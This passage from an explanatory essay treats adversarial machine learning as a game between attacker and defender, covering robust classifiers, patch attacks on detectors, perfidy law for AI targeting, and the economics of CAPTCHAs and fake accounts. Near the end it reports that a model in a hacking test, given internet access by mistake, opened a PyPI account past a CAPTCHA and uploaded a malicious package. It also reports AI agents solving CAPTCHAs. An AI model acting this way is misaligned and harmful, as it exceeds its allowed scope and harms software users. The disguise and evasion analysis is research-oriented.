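For large networks, exploitability can only be estimated. The defender trains a new attack against the final mixture and measures how much accuracy falls, but a stronger attack might lower it further. The measured value is therefore a lower bound on true exploitability, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

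### Mixtures of image classifiers

Xie and colleagues' method for training a mixture, FRAT, updates several networks at once. After each batch of attacked images, it adjusts every network's weights and raises the probability of using the networks with the lowest loss. In theory the attacks respond to the average of all past mixtures, but in the image tests they responded only to the current one. Robust accuracy, in percent, and training time were:

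| Images | Networks in the mixture | Robust accuracy | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 (plain adversarial training) | 47.6 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 48.5 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 49.4 | 3.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 (plain adversarial training) | 23.2 | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 23.9 | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 25.5 | 2.87 |

On CIFAR-10, four networks gained 1.8 points but used more than four times the computation per step. Xie and colleagues did not test whether a single larger network, trained with the same total computation, would have gained as much. On CIFAR-100, the two-network mixture gained 0.7 points, apparently with no extra computation. But they also report that the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks, which does not fit the two times given for CIFAR-100, so one of those times may be a misprint.

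*Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the double oracle algorithm more directly. The defender's oracle searches for a new network design and new weights, and the attacker's oracle produces a new set of altered images. A linear program then finds the equilibrium mix. On CIFAR-10, the method classified 59.6% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 53.1% for AdvRush, the design search it builds on, and 45.9% for a standard network.

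With 100 attack steps, accuracy fell to 57.2% for the new method and 52.8% for AdvRush, so the longer search removed about a third of the new method's lead. Aung and colleagues tested only a one-step attack and PGD, which had greatly overstated the robustness of Pinot and colleagues' mixture. They do not report how much computing power they used to train the classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if plain adversarial training had the same amount.

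### Patches against object detectors

Printed patches that hide a person or vehicle from a camera are more like military camouflage than tiny changes to every pixel are. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds of such a contest. In each round they optimized patches to hide people from the current version of YOLOv10, a widely used object detector, then trained a new version on images with those patches pasted in. They trained one group of detectors on only the latest patches and another on the patches from all earlier rounds as well. They tested with new patches, made in the same way against the same detectors.

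The detectors trained on only the latest three patches forgot the earlier ones. Each did worse than its predecessor against the patches that the predecessor had trained on. Training on all earlier patches removed this problem without extra detector training, since every detector trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The comparison shows the difference between responding to the latest opponent and fictitious play.

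Even so, Bayer and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone was not enough to protect the detector efficiently. In the simplest setting, with one new patch per round and no memory of earlier ones, the detector's average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and false detections) was 0.52 with plain gray patches of the same size. The adversarial patches lowered it by 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. Patches from later rounds did more damage on average than those from the first. Bayer and colleagues did not compute an equilibrium mix of detectors, so their experiment does not show whether the double oracle algorithm would have done better.

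Making the patches is slow. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, needed 49.4 hours on one graphics card to make a single patch against an older YOLO detector by the usual method. Their method, which works on small random samples of the images, made 25 patches in 112.6 hours, or about 4.5 hours each. At these rates, five rounds with three patches each would take about 31 days by the usual method and less than three by the new one. The new method's patches were somewhat weaker, hiding 60.0% of objects on average compared with 66.9%.

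A weaker oracle can be better if its attacks are more varied. Lee and colleagues point out that the usual method tends to produce similar patches, which leaves blind spots in a detector trained on them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) likewise argues that a full test of a defense needs a diverse set of patches.

### Hostile sensors and false data

Some games are small enough to solve without an oracle. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, studies a network that combines measurements from many sensors, some controlled by an attacker. In one game with 20 sensors, the attacker chooses how far to falsify the measurements, and the defender chooses how extreme a measurement must be before the network ignores it. Each choice is a single number, so a small table can represent the whole game.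 Both sides randomize in equilibrium, and the payoff rises from 0.018 when the attacker controls two sensors to 0.110 when it controls four.

Drones that combined cameras, radar and thermal sensors would make the game much larger, because the attacker could choose a different disguise for each sensor. Work on related problems has begun. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) treats detecting false traffic data as a game between an attack policy and a detection policy, and describes PSRO as a way to handle games with too many policies to list. *PoolFlip* (2025) applies PSRO to the FlipIt game and reports that the trained defenders coped with a wider set of attackers. It also describes such uses of PSRO in cybersecurity as early-stage.

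### Attacks the oracle cannot find

An equilibrium covers only the attacks that the defender's search can produce. If the search is limited to square patches, the equilibrium does not account for a whole truck painted in zebra stripes. Real attackers also have a reason to look for the kinds of attack that the defender left out.

Defenders can partly address this by testing the finished mixture with a search they did not use in training. Xie and colleagues tested a mixture trained with Pinot and colleagues' method, which simulates an attacker that maximizes cross-entropy. Under a strong attack that also maximizes cross-entropy, the mixture classified 53.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 49.7% for plain adversarial training. When the attacker could also try a second loss function, accuracy fell to 45.0% for the mixture and 47.6% for plain adversarial training. The mixture's apparent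 advantage therefore depended on the attacker using the same loss as the defender's oracle.

FRAT kept its lead of 1.8 points in the same test. But Xie and colleagues did not try ARC, the attack that had reversed the apparent gains of earlier mixtures. The fresh patches in Bayer and colleagues' experiment are an easier test, because the same procedure produced the training patches. They test whether a detector has memorized its training patches, but not whether it would detect a person using a different kind of disguise.

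For linear classifiers and some neural networks, a proof can replace the search, but it covers only attacks within the perturbation budget. When a new kind of attack appears, the defender can add it to the collection and continue. In the two-sensor game, a defender whose search had missed the heat screen would get 0.4 instead of the expected 0.8 when the first screens arrived. If the defender had kept the visual detector, one more round would raise the guarantee to 0.582 without training a new detector.

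## Unequal costs of error and the law of armed conflict

The two-sensor game counts only detections, so a drone that struck everything on the road would get a perfect score. A real defender must also avoid striking civilians, and usually treats hitting a civilian as a much worse error than letting a combatant escape. An attacker can exploit that caution.

Suppose that striking a civilian counts 20 times as much as missing a combatant. If P is the probability that a vehicle is military, striking has an expected cost of 20(1 − P) and holding fire has an expected cost of P. Striking is better only if

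P > 20(1 − P), so P > 20/21, or about 95.2%

The odds that the vehicle is military must therefore exceed 20 to 1 before the defender strikes, and the attacker only has to look civilian enough to keep the odds below that. Suppose half the vehicles on a road are military, and one type of green truck is 100 times as common among the military vehicles as among the civilian ones. The odds that such a truck is military are 100 to 1, so the defender strikes. If each change to the truck's appearance halves the odds, three changes protect it, since 100/8 is 12.5. If both errors were equally bad, the defender would strike at any odds above 1 to 1, and the attacker would need seven changes.

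A defender who knows about the disguise can recalculate the odds, as the adversary-aware spam filter did, but this helps less when false alarms do so much harm. If the attacker copies a common civilian van, the defender will strike such vans only when military ones outnumber civilian ones by more than 20 to 1, so each civilian van can protect up to 20 military ones.

### When the defender stops flagging

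The threshold game with three patterns, worth 1, 2 and 3 to an attacker, has the same feature. Half of the people are attackers, detection costs an attacker 4, and the patterns make up 50%, 30% and 20% of normal traffic. The equilibrium depends on the cost of a false alarm:

| False-alarm cost | Probability needed to justify an alarm | Probability that a user of pattern 3 is an attacker | Probability of an alarm for pattern 3 | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
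|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.6% | 55.6% | 0.5 | 1 | −1.875 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 71.4% | 0.25 | 2 | −2.5 |
| 15 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 0.25 | 2 | −2.75 |
| 25 | 86.2% | 83.3% | 0 | 3 | −3 |

In the first three rows, attackers use pattern 3 just often enough to keep the defender undecided about flagging it. Above a cost of 20, they no longer have to limit their use of it. Even if every attacker uses pattern 3, flagging it gains the defender 4 and loses more than 4 (20 × 0.2), so the defender never flags it and the attacker takes the full reward of 3.

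The defender flags pattern 3 a quarter of the time when the penalty for a false alarm is anywhere between 8 and 20, but abruptly stops flagging it above 20. If the penalty for a false alarm were 20 times the reward for a detection, as in the drone example, the defender would flag only patterns that fewer than 5% of normal users showed.

### A price or a cap

In the game, each false alarm lowers the defender's payoff. The defender could instead cap the false-alarm rate, for example by flagging at most 2% of normal users. Dritsoula and colleagues cite an older model of this kind by Avenhaus and colleagues, in which an inspector chooses a statistical test with a given false-alarm probability.

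With a 2% cap on false alarms, the defender in the example can flag pattern 3 in 10% of cases, which lowers the attacker's payoff from 3 to 2.6. A penalty on false alarms, used instead of the cap, would almost never lead to this result. Each of the first few percentage points of false alarms lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.2, so the defender would accept all of them if the penalty were below 20 and none if it were above 20.

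A cap on the false alarm rate also protects normal users when there are more attackers. Suppose the penalty for a false alarm is 25 and attackers rise from half of the people to 80%. A defender guided by the penalty then flags pattern 2 a quarter of the time and pattern 3 half of the time, so the share of normal users flagged rises from zero to 17.5%. Under the cap it stays at 2%. In a war, using a penalty instead of a cap would put civilians in more danger wherever more combatants were near them. But a cap on the rate does not limit the number of mistakes, since 2% of 10,000 civilian vehicles is 200, and it gives the defender no reason to make fewer mistakes than the cap allows.

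### Cost-sensitive robustness

These examples treat every false alarm as equally harmful, but mistaking an ambulance for a tank is worse than mistaking it for a delivery van. Ordinary adversarial training ignores such differences. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses a cost matrix to specify how harmful it is to mistake each class for each of the others. It adapts Wong and Kolter's training method, which gives provable robustness, to focus on the harmful mistakes. On simple networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, this substantially reduced the cost-weighted error under attack while maintaining accuracy.

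An invented example shows how the costs can reverse the choice of classifier. Half of the vehicles are military, and striking a civilian vehicle again counts 20 times as much as missing a military one:

| | Military vehicles an attacker can make look civilian | Civilian vehicles an attacker can make look military | Average error | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 30% | 10% | 20% | 1.15 |
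| Classifier B | 50% | 2% | 26% | 0.45 |

Classifier B makes more errors but has less than half the cost. It is also much easier to evade, because an attacker who wants to protect a truck needs only a false negative, the error with the lower cost. False positives, which have the higher cost, would interest an attacker who wanted the defender to waste weapons or be blamed for killing civilians.

In 2023 Xin, Backes and Zhang extended cost matrices to randomized smoothing, a way of proving robustness that also works for larger networks. The same year, Pfrommer and colleagues designed networks to resist attackers who want only one kind of error, such as spam that passes as legitimate mail. None of this work explains how to set the costs, though for weapons the law provides part of the answer.

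### What the law requires of the side that strikes

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Additional Protocol I of 1977*. The word "attack" has a different meaning in the Protocol than in game theory. A drone operator is the defender in the game because the operator chooses the classifier, but under Article 49 any act of violence against the adversary is an attack, "whether in offence or in defence".

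Four rules bear directly on errors of classification:

- **Distinction** (Article 48). The parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives.
- **Doubt** (Articles 50 and 52). If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, the person counts as one. The rule for objects is narrower. It covers things normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, when it is doubtful whether they are in military use.
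- **Precautions** (Article 57). Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify the target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military.
- **Proportionality** (Articles 51 and 57). Even an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

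The duty to verify adds the option of looking again, which the threshold calculation left out. Suppose a second look is half as bad as missing a combatant and always shows whether the target is one. The defender should then strike at once only if P is above 97.5%, hold fire if P is below 50%, and look again in between. The attacker now has to make seven changes to the green truck from the first example instead of three, because the defender will look again unless the odds fall below 1 to 1. Verification protects civilians and makes evasion harder, if the defender has time for it and the second look uses evidence that the disguise does not affect.

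Proportionality depends on facts about the surroundings. Even a classifier that recognized every military truck correctly would not show whether a truck was parked beside a school or how much destroying it would help militarily.

The Protocol also limits how the defender may respond to cheating. Under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties toward civilians, and the Protocol prohibits reprisals against civilians. If an army disguises its trucks as civilian vans, its opponent may not start treating every van as a target. In many repeated games the threat of retaliation deters cheating, but here the law prohibits the most direct form of retaliation. It instead requires the hiding army not to use civilians as shields and, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas.

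Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, as White, Kwik and Velenczei note in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), an article from the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute. Customary law, which develops from state practice, binds non-members too and includes many of the same rules. The Protocol covers conflicts between states. Wars against armed groups raise separate questions, which Jackson discusses for Iraq, Afghanistan, Somalia and Pakistan in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts*.

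### Ruses and perfidy

A high threshold for striking gives the attacker a reason to look civilian, but some ways of doing so are illegal. Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the adversary to believe that the law protects someone, or that the adversary must grant protection, with the intent to betray that confidence. The Protocol's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Ruses are lawful because they do not exploit trust in legal protection. The Protocol's examples of ruses are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

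Applied to the disguises an attacker might use against a drone, these rules give:

| Attacker's move | Status under Protocol I |
|---|---|
| Painting stripes on a military truck | Lawful camouflage |
| Flying an unarmed foam drone that looks armed | Lawful decoy |
| Putting a red cross on an ammunition truck | Prohibited by Article 38, even if nobody is hurt |
| Disguising a supply truck as a civilian van to get it past a drone | Probably not perfidy, because the disguise does not kill, injure or capture anyone |
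| Using the same van to get close to soldiers and shoot them | Perfidy |

The supply truck is a difficult case because Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack or an operation preparing for one, and not every delivery of supplies is part of such an operation. Article 37 may therefore not prohibit disguising the truck as a civilian vehicle, which is the disguise that benefits most from a cautious classifier.

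States also disagree about exactly what the rule covers. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, quotes the US Defense Department's manual, which suggests that feigning protection to capture enemies may be lawful, although Protocol I prohibits it.

*The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) treats the ban as part of a system of incentives for fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians. The three-pattern game shows how much such an incentive could help the defender. Suppose that a false alarm adds 25 to the defender's loss, so that the defender never flags anyone, and that pattern 3 is a perfidious disguise. If attackers who use pattern 3 expect punishment to lower their payoff by more than 1 on average, they switch to pattern 2. The defender's loss then falls from 3 to 2 without any false alarms. But the threat works only if attackers think that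 someone will catch and punish them.

### Patterns that fool only machines

Under Article 37, perfidy depends on an adversary's confidence and belief, which a classifier does not have. White and colleagues imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian transponder codes and moves like a medical evacuation. The enemy's software classifies it as protected and withholds fire. The convoy then releases armed drones that kill the defenders. No person misread a signal, so on a strict reading this would not be perfidy.

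White and colleagues reject that reading, arguing that software "relies" on a signal in the relevant sense if the signal leads it to hold fire as the law requires. They cite the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol (Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues, *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, 1987) for the ban's purpose, which is to keep signals of protection reliable. They also describe a "compliance paradox", in which an army's software becomes easier to exploit the more faithfully it respects protected status. If the law allowed this kind of deception, armies would therefore have a reason to make their software ignore protective signals.

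White and colleagues extend their reading to patterns that mean nothing to people. An attacker might broadcast apparent noise that enemy software recognizes as a medical convoy. They regard this as equivalent to a false emblem if someone designed the signal to exploit protection and then used it to kill. This conclusion depends on intent, which is hard to prove if a state can blame its system's training. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) addresses cases where no person planned the deception.

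The functional reading has difficulty with ordinary camouflage. Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* shows a T-shirt with a printed pattern that prevents a detector from registering its wearer. This resembles camouflage, because the software detects nobody and so makes no determination about protection. Zebra paint is a harder case if the software detects a vehicle but cannot identify its type, and holds fire because of that uncertainty. The paint has then led the software to grant protection. Calling this perfidy would be odd, since the Protocol expressly allows camouflage and the paint does not imitate anything civilian. A workable test would have to depend on whether the attacker imitated something protected, and not just on whether the software held fire.

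A pattern can also harm third parties, for example by making a weapon strike a civilian object. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack*, Kwik asks whether the weapon's user or the pattern's author then has the legal duties of an attacker. Kwik proposes that responsibility should pass to the pattern's author when the harm was foreseeable. This rule would cover the attacker in the cost-sensitive example who deliberately makes civilian vehicles look military.

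### Can the rules be written as numbers?

Setting a classifier to act above a probability t means weighting a wrongful strike t/(1 − t) times as heavily as a missed target, even if nobody chose that ratio. The ratio is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Stating the ratio lets lawyers and commanders object to it, and would also help with the Article 36 review, in which a state must determine whether using a new weapon would break the law.

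The treaty, however, contains no such ratio. It does not define doubt as a percentage, and if the slightest doubt were enough to rule out a strike, no strike based on a classifier would be lawful. The duty to verify concerns what people do as well as how sure they are. A commander who is 96% sure and could easily check must do so, even though the 20-to-1 rule would allow an immediate strike. Proportionality is even harder to quantify because it compares civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit, and the advantage of destroying the same truck can change within an hour.

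Mixed strategies raise a further problem when an alarm triggers an attack. At a false-alarm cost of 10, the defender in the three-pattern game flags a random quarter of the people who show pattern 3, about 29% of whom are harmless. This is no worse than a random customs inspection if flagged people only get a second look. But if they are targeted with a missile, the defender is choosing whom to attack by lottery among people whose status is equally doubtful, and the presumption of civilian status should protect all of them.

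Adaptation also makes any probability that the defender measured in advance unreliable. Suppose testing shows odds of 100 to 1 that a certain type of green truck is military, and the enemy then stops using nine-tenths of its green trucks because drones keep hitting them. The software has not changed, so the classifier's estimate is still about 99%. But civilians use as many of these trucks as before, so the true odds are now 10 to 1. One in 11 of the trucks the defender strikes is civilian, up from one in 101.

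The Dutch research institute HCSS (2025) warns that new technical terms such as "unintended engagements" may not match established legal standards. A false-alarm rate has this weakness because it counts a reasonable mistake made after careful checks the same as a strike that nobody tried to verify. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) maintains that the law requires context-specific human assessments. Numerical limits can still be useful as minimum requirements, because a system that fails them in testing is unfit for use, but passing them does not make a particular strike lawful.

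### Limits on which targets a machine may choose

Some legal limits can be modeled without weighing one kind of error against another, because they remove moves from the game. The ICRC's proposals for autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without human intervention, are mostly of this kind. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that recognized the bus correctly could still strike it while it was in civilian use, a mistake that is much less likely with a tank.

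These limits make classification easier, but the attacker can also use them to work out how to avoid being targeted. An army facing only autonomous weapons could move its soldiers by bus, and its opponent would then need people to decide whether to attack buses. The ICRC's view is that people should make that decision. It found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations, including against the wounded and those trying to surrender.

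States, which have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have accepted only part of this. According to the ICRC, their draft text of July 2026 would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also require human judgment and control, and testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". But it contained no ban on targeting people, and states had dropped the December 2025 version's restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. For a classifier, the testing requirement will mean little unless the tests include opponents who change their disguises in response to the classifier.

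In August the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warned that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Experts knew of no confirmed case of fully autonomous weapons directly targeting people. At the convention's review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a report by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one. But the convention's 128 member states failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). For now, only existing law and any stricter rules each army sets for itself limit these weapons.

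## Making attacks expensive: evidence from CAPTCHAs and bot detection

Cost imposition is a defense that makes attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, without making them impossible. It can work because an attacker who can always find a working disguise may still give up if the disguise costs more than it earns, as the spammer does in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

Let v be the value of a successful attempt to the attacker, s the chance of success and c the cost of an attempt. A profit-seeking attacker continues as long as

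sv > c

If each attempt costs c and a fraction s of attempts succeed, the average cost of a success is c/s, and the attacker breaks even when the value of a success, v, equals that cost. If an attempt costs 1 cent and one in five works, a success must be worth at least 5 cents. Halving s doubles the average cost of a success, as does doubling c. The defender can raise c, lower s, or lower v by, for example, closing fake accounts soon after they open.

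The defense also has a cost. Suppose H honest users go through a check for every attack it prevents. Let d be the damage an attack does, and let h be the cost per honest user, including the user's time and any business lost when people give up. Even if the check costs nothing to run, it is worthwhile only if d is greater than Hh.

### The market for solved puzzles

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to tell whether a visitor is a person or a program. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original idea as economic, since the task was meant to take people little effort but be expensive to automate. In early puzzles, visitors typed distorted letters.

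Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, point out that CAPTCHAs reverse the roles in spam filtering. The website invents the puzzles and the attacker's software has the harder job of recognizing them, whereas a spam filter has to recognize disguises the attacker invents. The researchers tested a program that solved 30% of puzzles from the early-2008 version of one popular CAPTCHA and 18% from the late-2009 version, while people solved 75–90%. By late January 2010 the provider had changed the CAPTCHA again, and nobody had updated the program.

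Software also had to compete with cheap labor. If a program costs $10,000 to write and workers charge $0.50 per 1,000 puzzles, the program has to solve 20 million puzzles before it becomes cheaper. At a success rate of 30%, that takes more than 65 million attempts, and websites usually changed their puzzles long before then.

Most attackers therefore paid people to solve CAPTCHAs. Motoyama and colleagues bought solutions from eight services over about five months, at prices from $1 to $20 per 1,000. The median answer took 14 seconds, and most services got 86–89% right. Competition had cut workers' pay from as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to about $0.75 in 2010. Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) reported a retail price of $0.70 to $1 per 1,000.

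New puzzles gave little protection against this workforce. In December 2009 Microsoft introduced one in which visitors had to tell cats from dogs. Within about six weeks a service was selling solutions for $4 per 1,000, twice its usual price.

CAPTCHAs could no longer keep bots out, but solving them still cost a spammer about 0.1 cents per email account. Motoyama and colleagues cite an estimate that advertising medicines by spam earned about 0.001 cents per message, so an account had to send about 100 messages to break even. This figure is rough because the revenue estimate comes from a single study of spam sent by a different route. An email provider could rely on the CAPTCHA until an account had sent about that many messages, and only then use a more expensive check, such as a code sent to a phone. Google did something similar when it saw repeated sign-ups from one internet address. Gmail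 accounts had sold for about $8 per 1,000 on the black market, and afterwards they were hard to find at any price.

### The bill for honest users

By 2014 software could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy, and websites were moving to pictures and checkboxes. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles and compared them with the fastest or most accurate published attacks:

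| Puzzle | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Bots, seconds | Bots, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA (Google), checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA (Google), pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest, slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The bots' results come from separate papers, some of them years older, and the providers may have changed their puzzles since. The comparison also depends on which people take part. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, timed 3,625 people, mostly students, who were using a university website and did not know about the study. They took 10.4 seconds on the reCAPTCHA pictures and got 93% right, so they were both faster and more accurate than the bot.

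Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. They assume a constant 100 million puzzles a day, based on a figure from 2010. They conclude that the second version of reCAPTCHA provides no real security and that websites should abandon it.

A puzzle that bots can solve may still deter attackers if solving it costs more than an account earns. reCAPTCHA also does poorly by this standard. The students averaged 3.53 seconds across checkboxes and pictures combined, which is worth 0.74 cents at $7.50 an hour. Solving services charge attackers 0.1 cents, so the puzzle costs an honest user about seven times as much as an attacker. If a website has 100 honest sign-ups for every fake account the puzzle prevents, honest users lose 74 cents' worth of time per prevented account.

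Some people also give up on CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up test by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started did not finish. They had to solve ten puzzles for a small payment, so fewer people would probably give up on a single puzzle on a website they wanted to use.

### AI agents as attackers

General-purpose AI models can attempt a puzzle without special training, but each attempt may take a lot of computation. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested browser-using AI agents on 20 types of puzzle. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every agent did far worse. The most expensive agent cost $94.60 to test and solved 5%.

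A year later the best agents were much better. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% on uncluttered pages. For eight of the types, they also tested a version that checked whether the clicks and drags fitted the intended way of solving the puzzle:

| Model | Correct answer is enough | Clicks and drags must fit too |
|---|---|---|
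| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |

If the cost of an attempt stays the same, the check multiplies the cost of a success with Claude by 3.7. But an attacker could switch to Gemini, and the cost of a success would then only about double if the two models cost the same per attempt. Labs have since released stronger models, so these scores may understate what agents can now do.

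Even a stronger model can get stuck on a CAPTCHA. During a hacking test that unintentionally gave it internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to open an account on PyPI, a public index of software. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the model examined the same pictures repeatedly until the puzzle expired. The CAPTCHA took up hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript, according to *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026), but the model did upload its malicious package. That much effort per account would be impractical for a spammer who needed thousands of accounts, but the model needed only one, so the CAPTCHA just delayed the attack.

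Specialized software is cheaper to run, and it may now recover quickly when the puzzle changes. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes research on a solver that improves with use and answered 85.4% of puzzles correctly. A website could reduce the accuracy of the solver's fast component to zero by changing its pictures, but the solver recovered every time in a simulation where the pictures changed monthly for a year.

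If real solvers can do the same, websites will lose the advantage that Motoyama and colleagues described. Suppose adapting software to a new puzzle costs $100 instead of $10,000. The software then becomes cheaper than workers who charge $0.50 per 1,000 correct answers after it has solved 200,000 puzzles instead of 20 million. A website would have to change its puzzles 100 times as often to keep the software unprofitable.

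### What a fake account has to earn

Many websites also send new users a code by text message. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of the prices, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives averages for the year to July 2025.

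An experiment by a NATO research center gives an idea of what the accounts can earn. According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, the center paid about €252 in late 2025 for more than 100,000 fake interactions on social media, delivered by more than 30,000 accounts. This is about 0.25 cents per interaction. Treating a euro as a dollar, a seller would need this many interactions to recover the price of a code:

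| Country of the phone number | Average price of a code | Interactions to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 40 |
| United States | $0.26 | 103 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 1,286 |
| Japan | $4.93 | 1,956 |

Each account in the experiment delivered only about three interactions, so a seller would have to use an account for about 12 orders of that size to cover the cost of a British code. On most platforms sellers had time to do this, because the majority of the fake accounts were still active four weeks later.

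Failed codes raise the cost of each working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If buyers pay the average US price for every attempt, including failures, a working account costs about $1.24 from the first vendor and less than $0.29 from the second.

A weak detector can make such accounts unprofitable. If a platform catches a fake account with probability p at each interaction, the account lasts 1/p interactions on average. A British account then loses money if p is above 2.5%, and a Japanese one if p is above about 0.05%. But false alarms also accumulate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest interactions would flag about 63% of honest users at least once in 1,000 interactions.

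The break-even point also depends on what the accounts are used to sell. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* cites an earlier finding that €10 could buy 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At those prices, selling 100 likes or two comments would cover the price of a British code. Vendors can also use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, so their cost per account may be well below the retail price.

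Better enforcement seems to raise the price of manipulation. Euromaidan Press' *NATO CoE's experiment*, which covers an earlier test by the same center, reports that manipulation costs more on platforms that remove fake accounts efficiently, because sellers pass on the cost of replacing them.

### Scores, devices and fees

Websites have been looking for checks that take less of an honest user's time. Since 2014, reCAPTCHA has analyzed visitors' behavior and shown picture puzzles only to those who seem suspicious. The 2018 version gives each visitor a score and lets the website decide what to do. Analyzing behavior spares most people a puzzle but relies on tracking them. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik cite a 2019 attack that obtained high scores with 97% accuracy.

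Device attestation uses a key stored in a phone or computer to prove that the device is genuine and runs approved software. An attacker then needs real devices and has to replace those that the website bans. A $100 phone adds 10 cents to the cost of each account if it opens 1,000 before it is banned, but $10 if it opens only ten. Vendors of text-message verification codes face similar hardware costs. Many platforms block virtual phone numbers, so reliable vendors need physical SIM cards and banks of phones. In Japan and Australia, expensive SIM cards and photo-identification rules keep the price of codes high. Attestation can also shut out honest people with old or unusual devices.

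A website can instead charge crawlers, the programs that collect its pages, a fee per page. At 0.1 cents a page, the operator of a crawler that collects a million pages pays $1,000, while someone whose program reads ten pages for them pays 1 cent. Unlike the time people spend on puzzles, the fee is income for the defender. But the website still has to recognize crawlers, because it can't charge one that it mistakes for a person.

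### Proof of work

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to complete a calculation for every email. In a common version, the computer tries different numbers until one, combined with the recipient's address and the time, produces a scrambled result that starts with k binary zeros. Finding that number takes about 2ᵏ tries on average, so each additional zero doubles the sender's work, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation. An ordinary user's computer would need only a few seconds, while a spammer would need far more computers.

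Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how long the proof-of-work calculation for each email would have to take to deter spammers. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day, including electricity and the internet connection, and that the spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per email and might do so again if spam became scarce. At that price, a spammer would earn $2 from 2,000 emails, and limiting a computer to that many a day would require at least 43 seconds of work per email.

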